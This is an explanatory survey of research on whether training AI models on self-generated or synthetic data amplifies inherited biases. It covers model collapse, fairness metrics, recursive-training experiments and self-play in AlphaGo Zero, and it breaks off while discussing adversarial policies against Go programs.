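# Whether self-generated training data removes or amplifies inherited biases

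## What inherited bias and self-generated training data are

An inherited bias is a systematic skew or error that an AI model learns from human text, images and decisions. Self-generated data is training data produced by the model being trained or an earlier version of it. Synthetic data is a broader term for the output of any model. Developers increasingly use both, in part because expert-written data is expensive and hard to produce in larger amounts, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues explain in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). If the human data was biased, the model output that replaces it may be biased too. Over repeated rounds of training on model output, the bias could grow, fade, or drift to a level that depends more on the model than on the people it learned from. Researchers have argued for each of these outcomes, though not always about the same kind of bias.

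### Three kinds of bias

The simplest kind of bias is a skewed share, such as too few women among the doctors in a dataset. To measure it in a model, researchers generate many outputs and count the stereotyped ones. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital professions, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew 100 surgeons, 100 cardiologists and 100 nurses. Two of the surgeons, one of the cardiologists and all of the nurses were women, so the shares of stereotyped outputs were 98%, 99% and 100%.

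Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used the US workforce, where women are 22% of surgeons and 48% of scientists, as the reference for what the share of women should be. They generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists in these images. Averaged over all the occupations, the share of women was 20 to 31 percentage points below the workforce figure, depending on the version. The newest version had the smallest shortfall, and the version just before it had the largest. Some of the shortfall may already have been in the models' training images, so it does not show that the models amplified the bias.

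*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) measures stereotypes in language models without counting outputs. It uses 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One sentence describes an important discovery, "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other has "male" in place of "female". The test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the words the two sentences share, given the word that differs. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would skew the result, because some names and group words are more common in the training text. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the shared words a higher probability in the more stereotyped sentence. A model without these stereotypes should score 50%, and the three models tested scored between 60.5% and 67.0%.

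Crowdworkers wrote the sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs, and many are flawed. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) cites a 2021 review that found only 3% of them admissible, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) had to clean up the dataset before using it. A change of a point or two on CrowS-Pairs is therefore weak evidence of a change in bias.

A model can also work better for one group than for another. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) gave the usual criterion for this: among the people for whom the correct answer is yes, the model should return a yes equally often in every group. The equal-opportunity gap is the distance from that ideal. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured it with short biographies, for each of which a language model had to pick the person's profession from two options. For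 a profession $c$, the gap is

$$\text{gap}_c = \text{TPR}_{c,\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people in the profession whom the model assigns to it. After some training on human-written biographies, the gap for attorneys was 20.5 points in favour of men. The wrong option there was "paralegal". For paralegals, where the wrong option was "attorney", the gap was 21.2 points in favour of women. So women who were attorneys came out as paralegals more often than their male colleagues did, and men who were paralegals more often came out as attorneys. To get one number for all 28 professions, Proskurina and colleagues took the root mean square of the gaps, which keeps the pluses and minuses from cancelling. It was 13.18 points.

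Some inherited errors have nothing to do with social groups. *AI Deception* (2023) gives the example of language models repeating the common misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that invite such answers, calls them imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely in the training text because people keep writing them. Learning the data more faithfully does not correct these errors, and *TruthfulQA* expected larger models to do worse for that reason. Models also pick up conventions that nearly all human sources follow, such as a standard opening in a board game, whether or not those conventions are good.

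The remedies differ too. A training process with access to medical evidence can detect the knuckle myth, but that kind of evidence can't settle how many of the surgeons in a set of pictures should be women, so somebody has to choose a reference.

### How a model's output becomes training data

The most direct way to generate training data is to have the model write it. Proskurina and colleagues did this in two ways. They kept the first 30 tokens (word pieces) of each human biography and had the model continue, which left roughly half of the text model-written. Separately, they put three human biographies into the prompt and asked for a new one, a method called few-shot generation. Developers also have models rewrite existing text. Yang and colleagues describe a method in which a model paraphrases web pages as encyclopedia-style articles or questions and answers. In the most extreme case,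 Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, 2026) gave models only the marker that opens a text and trained them on whatever they produced.

Models also label data. For one large web corpus in Yang and colleagues' survey, a language model rated pages for educational value, and the developers trained a classifier on its ratings to score the rest. A bias can enter the corpus through the pages the classifier keeps, even though the language model wrote none of the text.

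Another approach is to generate data and then select from it. In Self-Instruct, a model started from 175 example tasks and generated instructions with answers, more than 52,000 of which remained after a filter removed the poor ones. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) describes how to reject a flawed solution earlier, while the model is still writing it, which saves computation. Self-play, the approach behind the strongest board-game programs, has a model play against copies of itself or set problems for them. In a version for language models that Yang and colleagues review, a single model alternates between writing harder and harder queries as a challenger and answering them as a solver.

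Much of the reuse of model output is unplanned, because developers train on web text and models now write some of it. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026). One page in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited it. Among pages that appeared after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was 35%. Commercial sites account for most of this. In samples from 2026, the rate was around 9% on .com addresses and around 1% on .edu and .gov addresses.

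The evidence for the 35% figure is weaker than for the 10% figure. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that these pages are not a random subset of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, most of them presumably false alarms. But the sample came from Common Crawl, the public web archive that many training corpora start from, so it fairly represents what developers find before they filter. Some of the models' habits already appear in it. Bestvater and colleagues note that journalists and academics use the em dash a lot, that models trained on their writing use it more than people generally do, and that it is now about twice as frequent on the web as in 2023.

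Model-written text that a developer collects from the web may come from any model, so most of it is synthetic but not self-generated. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) makes the same distinction between a single round of training on a stronger model's output and repeated training on a model's own output. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on text from several sources, its own text helped it most. Text from a larger related model came second, text from a still more capable but differently trained Qwen model helped less, and text from a Llama model often did harm. They measured reasoning, mathematics and coding, not bias, but the ranking is a reason not to assume that results for one kind of synthetic data hold for the other.

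### Two baselines

A model amplifies a bias when it scores higher on a bias measure than the data it learned from. It preserves the bias if the scores match and reduces the bias if its score is lower. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, allows for all three outcomes at every stage of a language model's training. It leaves open whether synthetic data compounds a bias or only makes it harder to detect.

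For skewed shares, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used a simple formula. If $G$ is the percentage of women in a model's images of an occupation and $T$ the percentage in the training images, amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

How much a model appears to amplify bias depends on which part of the human data its output is compared with. Women were 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images and 10% in its output. The gap from an even split therefore grew from 25 points to 40, an amplification of 15 points. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job ("female mechanic"), and the test prompts never mention it. Among the training images whose captions left gender out, 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the output, so that comparison shows no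 amplification. Across 62 occupations, matching the captions more closely to the prompts cut average amplification from 12.57 points to 4.35.

Developers often start from an existing model and train it further, and this brings in a second baseline: the starting model. Proskurina and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, and trained it on 27,752 human biographies. The result wrote new biographies, they trained it on those, and so on. Each such round of producing data and training on it is a generation. These are some of their scores for the few-shot version:

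| Stage | CrowS-Pairs, gender (50% is ideal) | Equal-opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.63% | 10.32 |
| After the human biographies | 57.81% | 13.18 |
| Fourth generation on model-written biographies | 56.56% | 13.93 |

The middle row stands in for the human data, since a pile of biographies cannot take the CrowS-Pairs test. Against the starting model, the fourth generation is 0.93 points more stereotyped. Against the model fresh from the human biographies, it is 1.25 points less so. One researcher could report a rise and another a fall from the same run, and both would be right. (Neither should make much of it. The gender category of the original test has 262 pairs, so 1.25 points comes to three or four sentences.)

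The equal-opportunity gap ends 3.61 points above the starting model's. Training on human biographies added 2.86 of those points before the model saw any synthetic data, and the remaining 0.75 came afterward. Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the model-written biographies. As a control, Proskurina and colleagues kept training another copy on the human biographies alone for the same number of rounds, and its gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2.

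### What stays in the loop and what comes from outside

Training over several generations, each on data from the one before, is recursive training. It matters a lot what happens to the old data. Under replacement, developers discard it at each generation, as Proskurina and colleagues did with their synthetic biographies. Under accumulation, they keep it and add the new data on top. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training mixture at generation $t$ as

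$$D_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\,D_0 + \lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t}$$

where $D_0$ is the human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ the model's output and $\lambda_t$ the synthetic share. When $\lambda_t$ is 1, the human originals can influence the next model only through what the current one happens to reproduce. Sampling affects this too. The temperature setting, when it is below 1, makes likely outputs more likely still, so rare content can drop out before training even begins.

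A verifier accepts, rejects or scores generated data before a developer trains on it. It can be a program that runs generated code, a person, a second model, or the same model again. Yang and colleagues' survey describes one method in which a formal solver generates mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check, and another in which a model writes the prompts, answers them, and grades its own answers. Both methods have a verifier, but only the solver supplies grounding, which is information from outside the model. Human data, the rules of a game, test results, group labels and a written principle are all grounding. The 30 human tokens at the start of each of Proskurina and colleagues' continued biographies are also grounding, so even their model's training data was not entirely its own output.

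One view is that training on model output amplifies inherited bias, because a model overproduces what was already common in its data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists bias amplification among the risks, right after model collapse (the loss of rare content, and later of quality, under recursive training). A second view is that human data is itself the limit, and that a model trained on game outcomes or checked answers can avoid human errors and perhaps, as Yang and colleagues hope, exceed human ability. A third view is that bias settles at a level set by the model's prior, meaning what it favours before it sees the current generation's data. This would fit Alemohammad and colleagues' conclusion that self-training strengthens what a model already holds.

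## The view that training on model output amplifies bias

If a model overproduces what was common in its data, a second model trained on its output starts from more lopsided data than the first did, and its output is more lopsided still. Nothing in this process corrects the imbalance, because the later models are never trained on the original data.

Training on model output can pass on errors as well as distort proportions. Models usually make more mistakes about groups with few training examples, and if developers use a model to label data, the next model learns those mistakes as correct answers. People whom the model serves badly may stop using it, which leaves even less data about them. In medicine, *Clinical Model Autophagy* (2026) argues that much of the diagnostic value in patient data lies in rare diseases and unusual presentations, which a model leaves out when it writes records in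 the most expected words. The paper predicts, but does not measure, that after several rounds of training on such records, the model's picture of patients would drift towards "healthy" or "normal".

### How model collapse works

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of model collapse where each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. In early collapse, the models lose the tails of the distribution, the content that was already rare. In late collapse, their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the human data.

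Three kinds of error add up as models are trained on model output. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because a finite dataset misses some rare content by chance. A model may also be too simple for the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks will put much of its weight in the gap between them, where there was little or no data. Finally, the training procedure favors some solutions over others, which would cause error even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

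Sampling error alone is enough to amplify bias. If a learner copies the proportions of its sample perfectly, any kind of content missing from one generation's sample has probability zero in the next and can never come back. Kinds of content drop out this way until only one is left. Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for continuous data. If each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of points sampled from the previous curve, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

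They also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each 64-token block with another 64 tokens, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. They scored each generation by its perplexity on human-written test articles, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Fine-tuning on the human articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text alone then raised it by 20 to 28 points, but when they kept a random 10% of the human data in each round, performance degraded only slightly. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced.

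Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which probably made the loss of rare content worse because it looks for the most probable continuations.

### Losing a group and favouring the majority

Suppose that a group makes up 2% of the data, and a model that copies proportions perfectly generates 100 examples. The chance that none of them comes from the group is

$$(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.13$$

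This looks like a bias against small groups, but on average the group loses nothing. In the 87% of cases in which it survives, its average share is 2.3%, which makes up for the cases in which it vanishes. If $p_t$ is the group's share after $t$ generations and $n$ is the number of examples in each, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t]=p_0,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(p_t)=p_0(1-p_0)\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t\right]$$

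The expected share stays at 2% in every generation, but the spread around it grows, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points after one generation and 4.3 points after ten. If the loop runs long enough, the group disappears in about 98 runs out of 100 and makes up the whole dataset in the other two. Shumailov and colleagues derived the general rule that the chance of ending up with only one kind of content equals that kind's share of the original data.

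A model that systematically favours the majority behaves differently. Say it cuts a minority's share by a tenth in each generation. A group at 30% then falls to about 10% after ten generations, and it does so in every run. Larger datasets don't help against this. They do help against losses by chance: with 1,000 examples instead of 100, the 2% group's chance of vanishing in the first round is about two in a billion. (Content so rare that a dataset should contain it only once still has a 37% chance of vanishing, however large the dataset is.)

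So the disappearance of rare content is not evidence that models exaggerate stereotypes. If women are 30% of the engineers in a large dataset, sampling error will hardly change that figure. Bias grows steadily only if something shifts the figure in the same direction in each round of training, such as a low sampling temperature or a flaw in what the model learned. The theory of model collapse doesn't establish that direction, so the question needs experiments.

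### Chains of image models

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, built chains of models and tracked what happened to different groups. In some chains, a single image generator supplied the pictures throughout, and each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. In others, each generator also learned from the previous generator's pictures. The data were two sets of digits, coloured to create artificial groups, and two sets of faces. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the classifiers predicted whether a face was labelled attractive, and the groups were genders. On FairFace, they predicted gender, and the groups were combinations of race and age.

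Passing on labels alone lowered accuracy on the digits by 10 to 15% over 40 generations, and on FairFace from 57% to chance within ten. When each generator was also trained on the previous one's output, the CelebA pictures became useless for training between the first and fifth generations. Accuracy on CelebA fell by 15%, and the disadvantaged gender group eventually made up 0% of the generated faces.

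When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was near 100% and fairness was near perfect. The decline appeared only in comparison with the original data. A developer without clean human data to test on would therefore get no warning, which is one of the better arguments for taking the amplification view seriously.

The direction of the change is less clear. In one set of digits, the images converged on something like an 8, or all the digits superimposed, and the two colour groups stayed about equal. On CelebA the advantaged group came to dominate, but its faces fell into the unfavourable class, against the original balance of labels. On FairFace the pictures deteriorated while the groups stayed balanced. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which category will dominate, which fits chance losses and quirks of the models better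 than a steady pull towards the majority. A classifier trained on the original data measured the group shares, and it is presumably less reliable on badly degraded pictures. The chains are also a worst case, in which each model learned only from the one before it. Using half real data slowed the decline a great deal.

Their remedy, STAR, changes which examples go into each training batch. For a batch of size $b$, it draws a pool of $b + r$ examples, uses a classifier to label each one by group, and aims to take an equal number from every combination of group and class. If a combination has too few examples, STAR fills the remaining places with random examples from the pool. The extra $r$ was 25% of the batch size on three datasets and 33% on the fourth.

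In the chains of classifiers, STAR reduced the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets. It failed on FairFace because the generator produced too few faces from six of the seven racial groups for the quotas to work. In the chains of generators, STAR usually worked best when it chose the generators' training data. Used this way, it preserved more of the balance between groups on all four datasets, but it could not make the groups equal on CelebA, and the classifiers still became less fair on one set of digits. STAR can only choose among the pictures that a generator makes. It also relies on group labels from a classifier trained on human annotations, so the correction comes partly from outside the loop.

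### Political slant without collapse

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tried to separate growing bias from model collapse. They had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continue passages of US political news, trained it on model-written text, and repeated this over several cycles. The output leaned increasingly to the right. They then tried three countermeasures, including accumulation, but the slant grew even where these kept collapse under control.

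They also looked for neurons whose activity tracked the slant or the loss of quality, and found largely different neurons for each. This evidence is correlational and comes from one old model, but like the arithmetic above, it indicates that losing quality and acquiring a slant are separate problems, so a developer who has prevented one may still have the other.

### Gender gaps in model-written biographies

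Proskurina and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that bias grows before there are clear signs of collapse, and they call this fairness collapse. Their experiment had four versions of five rounds each. The model either continued human biographies (seeded generation) or wrote new ones (few-shot generation). Training either carried on from the previous round's model or restarted from the same checkpoint each time. This is the equal-opportunity gap across the 28 professions, in points, next to the control that kept training on human biographies:

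| Round | Human text | Seeded, carried on | Few-shot, carried on | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | – | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |

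All 20 figures for model-written text are above 13.18 and all the later ones for human text are below it, which is good evidence that the model-written text widened the gap. In the seeded run that carried on from round to round, the gap for nurses grew from 8.75 points in favour of women to 42.75, and the gap for attorneys grew from 20.5 points in favour of men to 48.95.

However, the figures for single professions vary widely between rounds. In the same run, the gap for fashion and art models went from 6.58 points in favour of men to 21.37 in favour of women by round four, then to 23.56 in favour of men in round five. Proskurina and colleagues report one result per version and no error bars, so the differences between versions are weak evidence of real change.

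The first round supports their claim about timing. The gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.6 points. The later rounds are harder to reconcile with a model that still performs well. By round five, the MMLU score had fallen from 42.14% to 32.08% in the seeded run that continued, and to 24.63% in the few-shot run, which is about what guessing would give.

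MMLU is also a poor indicator of collapse here. After four rounds, the seeded run scored 33.82% and the copy trained only on human biographies scored 34.57%, so nearly all of the seeded run's drop came from repeated training on short biographies, regardless of who wrote them.

Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on each round's own training data, and text that a model has written is easier for it to predict. They take the improvement from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded run as a sign that the model was still getting better at predicting text, but one would also expect perplexity on such data to fall in early collapse. When Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on human text, it got worse.

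Bias also did not rise steadily on every measure. In the few-shot run that continued, the gap peaked at 18.82 in round two and fell back to 13.45, while the share of professions the model got right dropped from 80% to 72%. Over those last three rounds, the gap for attorneys almost closed, but the gap for teachers widened from 8 points to 25. On the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, the seeded run scored 61.25% in round one and 55.63% in round five. The round-five score was lower than the score after training on the human biographies and identical to the score before any of this training. On SoFA, another stereotype benchmark, the seeded run's bias score did rise clearly, from 0.509 to 1.020.

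Proskurina and colleagues therefore have a solid result about one measure in one very small model, but their result about the order in which problems appear is much weaker.

### When users respond to the model

A deployed model also affects who supplies the next round of prompts. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated a service that gradually loses the users it serves badly. They had no data on real users, so they set the rate of loss themselves. In their news experiment, left-leaning articles fell from 40% of the prompts to 22% over three generations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, continued the articles and then trained on its continuations. Each generation was tested on 1,000 other articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. A classifier rated the model's continuations,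 and the share that leaned right should be about 0.5 for an unbiased model.

The right-leaning share rose from 0.56 to 0.71. Training on human-written articles with the same shrinking proportion from the left raised the share only to 0.60, so about three quarters of the increase came from using model-written text. The simulated loss of users seems to have mattered less. With the older Llama-2-7B, the final score was 0.740 when the left-leaning proportion shrank and 0.746 when it stayed at 40%.

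The paper is inconsistent about the starting mix of articles, which makes the result harder to interpret. The description of the experiment lists 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, but the dataset statistics and the 40% figure imply the reverse. If most of the articles leaned right, which seems more likely, the model amplified the slant of its training data. If most leaned left, it drifted towards a slant that did not come from that data.

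Another experiment compared accuracy on easy maths problems from Chinese school exams with accuracy on hard ones from international olympiads. Over the generations, the gap narrowed because accuracy on the easy problems fell towards accuracy on the hard ones. Overall accuracy fell, but anyone who tracked only the gap would have recorded an improvement.

Their remedy generates at least four continuations for each prompt and scores them for fluency and for similarity to the human-written continuation, weighting similarity three times as heavily. It trains on the best ones and takes more of the data from the disadvantaged group. On the news task, this reduced bias more than the four alternatives they tried. On a second task, which measured a growing preference for factual over creative writing, it came second to accumulation, which brought the model close to the results with real data. The remedy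 depends on a good deal of outside information, because it uses both the human continuation and each prompt's group.

On the news task, accumulation only slowed the rise in bias. Wang, Cai and colleagues note that they did not see the fall towards 0.5 that Wang, Wu and colleagues had reported with accumulation.

The training method also mattered. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They chose the pairs by writing quality alone. Over three generations, the right-leaning share went from 0.63 to 0.61 and the quality of the text improved. So a model can train on its own output without its slant growing, at least for a few rounds and with a verifier that scores the writing.

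### Experiments with little or no amplification

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, began with the intuition that generated data would amplify bias. They added generated pictures to the training data of image classifiers for up to ten generations and found that the effect varied by dataset. On coloured digits, most measures of bias barely changed, even when the colours were unevenly distributed from the start, although accuracy on the worst-off subgroups varied a lot between classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos, classifiers trained from scratch became fairer on two of three measures, while the smallest lost up to 20% of its accuracy. Classifiers that began with pretrained weights more often declined in both accuracy and fairness. On Hard ImageNet, where the background is often enough to identify the object,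 all the classifiers came to rely less on the background.

This was a milder test than the chains that Wyllie and colleagues built. The original pictures stayed in the mix throughout, and a filter removed poor generated ones. To explain the variety of outcomes, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a model's bias $B$ changes by a factor in each generation:

$$B_{t+1}=(1-\gamma_M)\,\bigl(1+\delta_D+\delta_Q(1-q_t)+\delta_U u_t\bigr)\,B_t$$

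Here $\gamma_M$ is the classifier's capacity to resist bias, $\delta_D$ reflects the bias in the dataset, $q_t$ is the quality of the generated data, and $u_t$ is the extent to which the generator over-represents common content. The constants $\delta_Q$ and $\delta_U$ set how much $q_t$ and $u_t$ matter. Bias grows if the whole factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. They did not fit the formula to their results, so it is consistent with almost any outcome. It does usefully allow for a generator that over-represents common content without increasing the next model's bias.

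Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether training on model output strengthens a shortcut that language models use to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence uses only words from the first, it usually does follow, so models learn to predict that it follows whenever the words overlap. The shortcut fails for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Zhang and Pavlick trained a Llama-2-7B model on human-written pairs, had it generate 1.8 million new ones, and trained classifiers further on samples of them. They expected scores to rise on an ordinary test and fall on a test designed to catch the shortcut, but this happened clearly for only one of six starting models. Classifiers trained further on human-written data usually scored higher on the shortcut test, but by less than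 they had expected.

The generator did overproduce the shortcut. Among pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, complete overlap occurred in 1.6% of the human data and 3.9% of the generated data. But overlap also roughly doubled among pairs in which it doesn't follow, so the shortcut was barely more reliable. With equal numbers of each label, a classifier that answered yes to every overlapping pair would have been right on about 90% of those pairs in the human data and 91% in the generated data. When Zhang and Pavlick put together a generated dataset in which the shortcut always worked, accuracy on the cases where it misleads dropped towards zero.

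## The view that self-play and learning from outcomes escape human bias

In nearly all the experiments on bias amplification, a model learned to imitate another model's output, with no feedback on whether that output was right. Some researchers expect better results when a model learns from the outcomes of its own actions. An outcome can contradict what the model learned from people, so training on it can correct an inherited error.

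### The case for learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view. Silver and Sutton specialise in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They argue that an agent trained to imitate human thinking may inherit its flawed assumptions and biases. An agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by running experiments, and more text from the same period would not have helped. Without testing ideas against reality, they write, even a sophisticated agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". On this point they agree with the researchers who expect amplification.

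They have a similar objection to human ratings. If an expert scores a proposed action before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer rewards that measure consequences, such as a student's exam results when the agent is a language tutor. People can also supply such rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good after eating it, rather than predicting this from the recipe.

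Sutton goes further in Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab. He calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed argues that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, and for now that takes human experts. An agent's record of its own games is also self-generated data, so their objection is to data without feedback from an environment. They also differ from Elon Musk, who plans to have a model rewrite human knowledge and train on the result.

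Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Fortune (2026) reported at his departure that many considered him one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents. Huang and Lin, who work for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, sum up the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Sutton is less opposed to human data. He says in the interview that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that he objects to systems that stop learning once they have it.

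The evidence for the view comes mostly from games, and above all from a Go program that Silver's team built in 2017.

### How AlphaGo Zero generated its data

AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from the games of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and trained without human games.

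Its neural network takes a board position $s$ and returns a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through this move, $P$ is the network's initial probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high $P$ that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. The moves the search tries most are usually much stronger than the moves with the highest $P$, because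 the search has looked ahead.

When a game ends, the rules determine the winner. The result $z$ is $+1$ for positions where the player to move went on to win and $-1$ for the others. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\pi$ holds the search's probabilities for the moves and $k$ is a small constant. The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards the choices of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

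Most of this data reflects the network's own judgement, because the search relies on the network's evaluations and the network then learns to imitate the search. The outside information is the result of the game and the rules that determine it. If the network overrates an opening, the search will too, but games with that opening will keep ending worse than the network predicted, and the first term will correct the error.

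The program's training also protected against losing rare moves. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move could be tried, and sampled the first 30 moves of each game at a temperature of 1. A move that had vanished from recent games could therefore return, unlike content lost in model collapse. Before a new network could generate games, it had to beat the current best one in more than 55% of 400 games, so the loop had a verifier based on the rules of Go.

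### Which human habits survived

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, a larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master used the same algorithm and network design, but its training began with human games. It also used handcrafted descriptions of the board, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games.

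Silver and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training an identical network to predict moves in human games from an online Go server. This network chose the same move as professional players in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network had no further training through self-play, so the experiment compares self-play only with pure imitation.

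The paper is inconsistent about which network did better on a related test, predicting the winners of professional games. According to the text, the human-trained network was better, but in the table of errors the self-play network had the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207.

The 40-day network matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, more often than the weaker 3-day network did. The 40-day network was also larger, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the program doesn't seem to have become stronger by moving ever further from human play.

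The opening patterns fit this reading. Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, from books and from one another. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered five common ones without having seen them, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. After 10 hours of training it favoured a weak corner move, and after 47 hours its most frequent sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play. It later dropped that for a variation that professionals had not known. Training neither rewarded nor penalised a sequence for being one that people play, so a human convention could persist as long as the program found nothing better.

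AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in a different order from human players. Ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

### Why the rules of Go are enough

Go is a zero-sum game for two players, which means that one player's win is the other's loss, and neither has hidden information. In a game like this, every position has a true value. At the end of the game, the rules set it at $+1$ or $-1$ for the player to move. For earlier positions, it follows from the positions one move later:

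$$v^*(s)=\max_a\,\bigl[-v^*(s_a)\bigr]$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and the minus sign reflects that the turn passes to the opponent. In principle, one could work backwards from finished games to the value of every position without any human examples. A player who always chooses the best move gets at least this value against any opponent. If there are several best strategies, any of them guarantees this value, because the two players do not have to coordinate on one.

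Many situations outside games lack this last property. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. A program that trains against copies of itself may settle on either side, and will have a perfect record either way. If it settles on the left in a country where people keep right, it will crash every time. The goal of avoiding a crash gives no reason to prefer one side, so the program needs information about local drivers.

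Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, make this argument about real driving. They cite earlier work on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Diplomacy, where players need allies. In both games, self-play programs developed conventions that worked badly with human partners. Silver and colleagues described their own approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games with no hidden information.

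### Blind spots in Go programs

Even in Go, the guarantee covers the best strategy, which a program may not find in a finite number of games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested this on KataGo, a very strong program that learned by self-play. The researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program only to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

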